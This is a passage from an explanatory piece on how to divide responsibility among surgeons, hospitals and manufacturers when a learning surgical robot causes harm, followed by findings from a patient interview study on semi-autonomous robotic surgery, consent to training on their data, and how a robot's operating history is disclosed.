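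The hospital decided to let the robot learn, to share it between surgeons, and perhaps to save money by not hiring a reviewer. It could have prevented the accident by loading the right profile, but it cannot inspect the inner workings of a policy that the manufacturer trained.

The manufacturer chose what counts as feedback, how much an update may change the robot's behaviour and which tests the update must pass. It can also compare robots in many hospitals, so it has the best chance of spotting harmful behaviour early. The argument against holding the manufacturer solely responsible is that it does not control how surgeons behave, and might respond by selling only locked models.

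It seems fairest to hold responsible whoever could have prevented the harm. A surgeon should answer for ignoring a clear warning that left her time to act, and a hospital for a wrong profile or a skipped review. The manufacturer should answer for behaviour that the robot learned within its permitted limits and that nobody at the hospital could have seen. National laws may divide responsibility differently. *The robotic PIANO*, a review of robotic training and human factors, recommends that every automated function come with a statement of its handover plan, the ways it can fail, who may override it and which supervisor is accountable. For a learning robot, that statement would need a new date after each update, and the log would have to show which version was running and what the surgeon had been told.

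### What patients should know

For *Patients' perceptions of ethical issues in semi-autonomous robot-assisted surgery* (2026), Wu, Varnado and colleagues interviewed 50 people who had recently had surgery at Vanderbilt University Medical Center. 56% were quite or extremely willing to have an operation in which a robot did some things by itself, but only 14% were as willing if the robot controlled decisions that could cause a disability. All 50 expected the surgeon to be in the room, and some worried that surgeons who relied on robots would no longer be able to finish an operation without one.

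Nearly everyone interviewed (98%) wanted to know how the robot would be used, 76% whether it would collect their data for training, and 74% how the surgeon would deal with a failure. These figures probably overstate interest among patients in general, because fewer than one in ten of the people approached took part, and people who agree to an hour's interview about robots may be unusually curious. The interviewers also began by describing some benefits of such robots, which may have made people more willing.

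A patient can consent to a robot that learned from other people and still refuse to let it learn from her own operation. A hospital could respect her refusal by leaving the recording of her surgery out of the robot's next update, though it should still keep a log for safety.

In the interviews, 70% of patients also wanted to know how many times the robot had performed their operation, and some did not want to be among the first. This question is harder to answer when the robot changes. If it has removed 400 gallbladders but its software was updated last night, answering "400" would be misleading and answering "none" would alarm the patient needlessly. The surgeon could give the number and explain what changed in last night's update.
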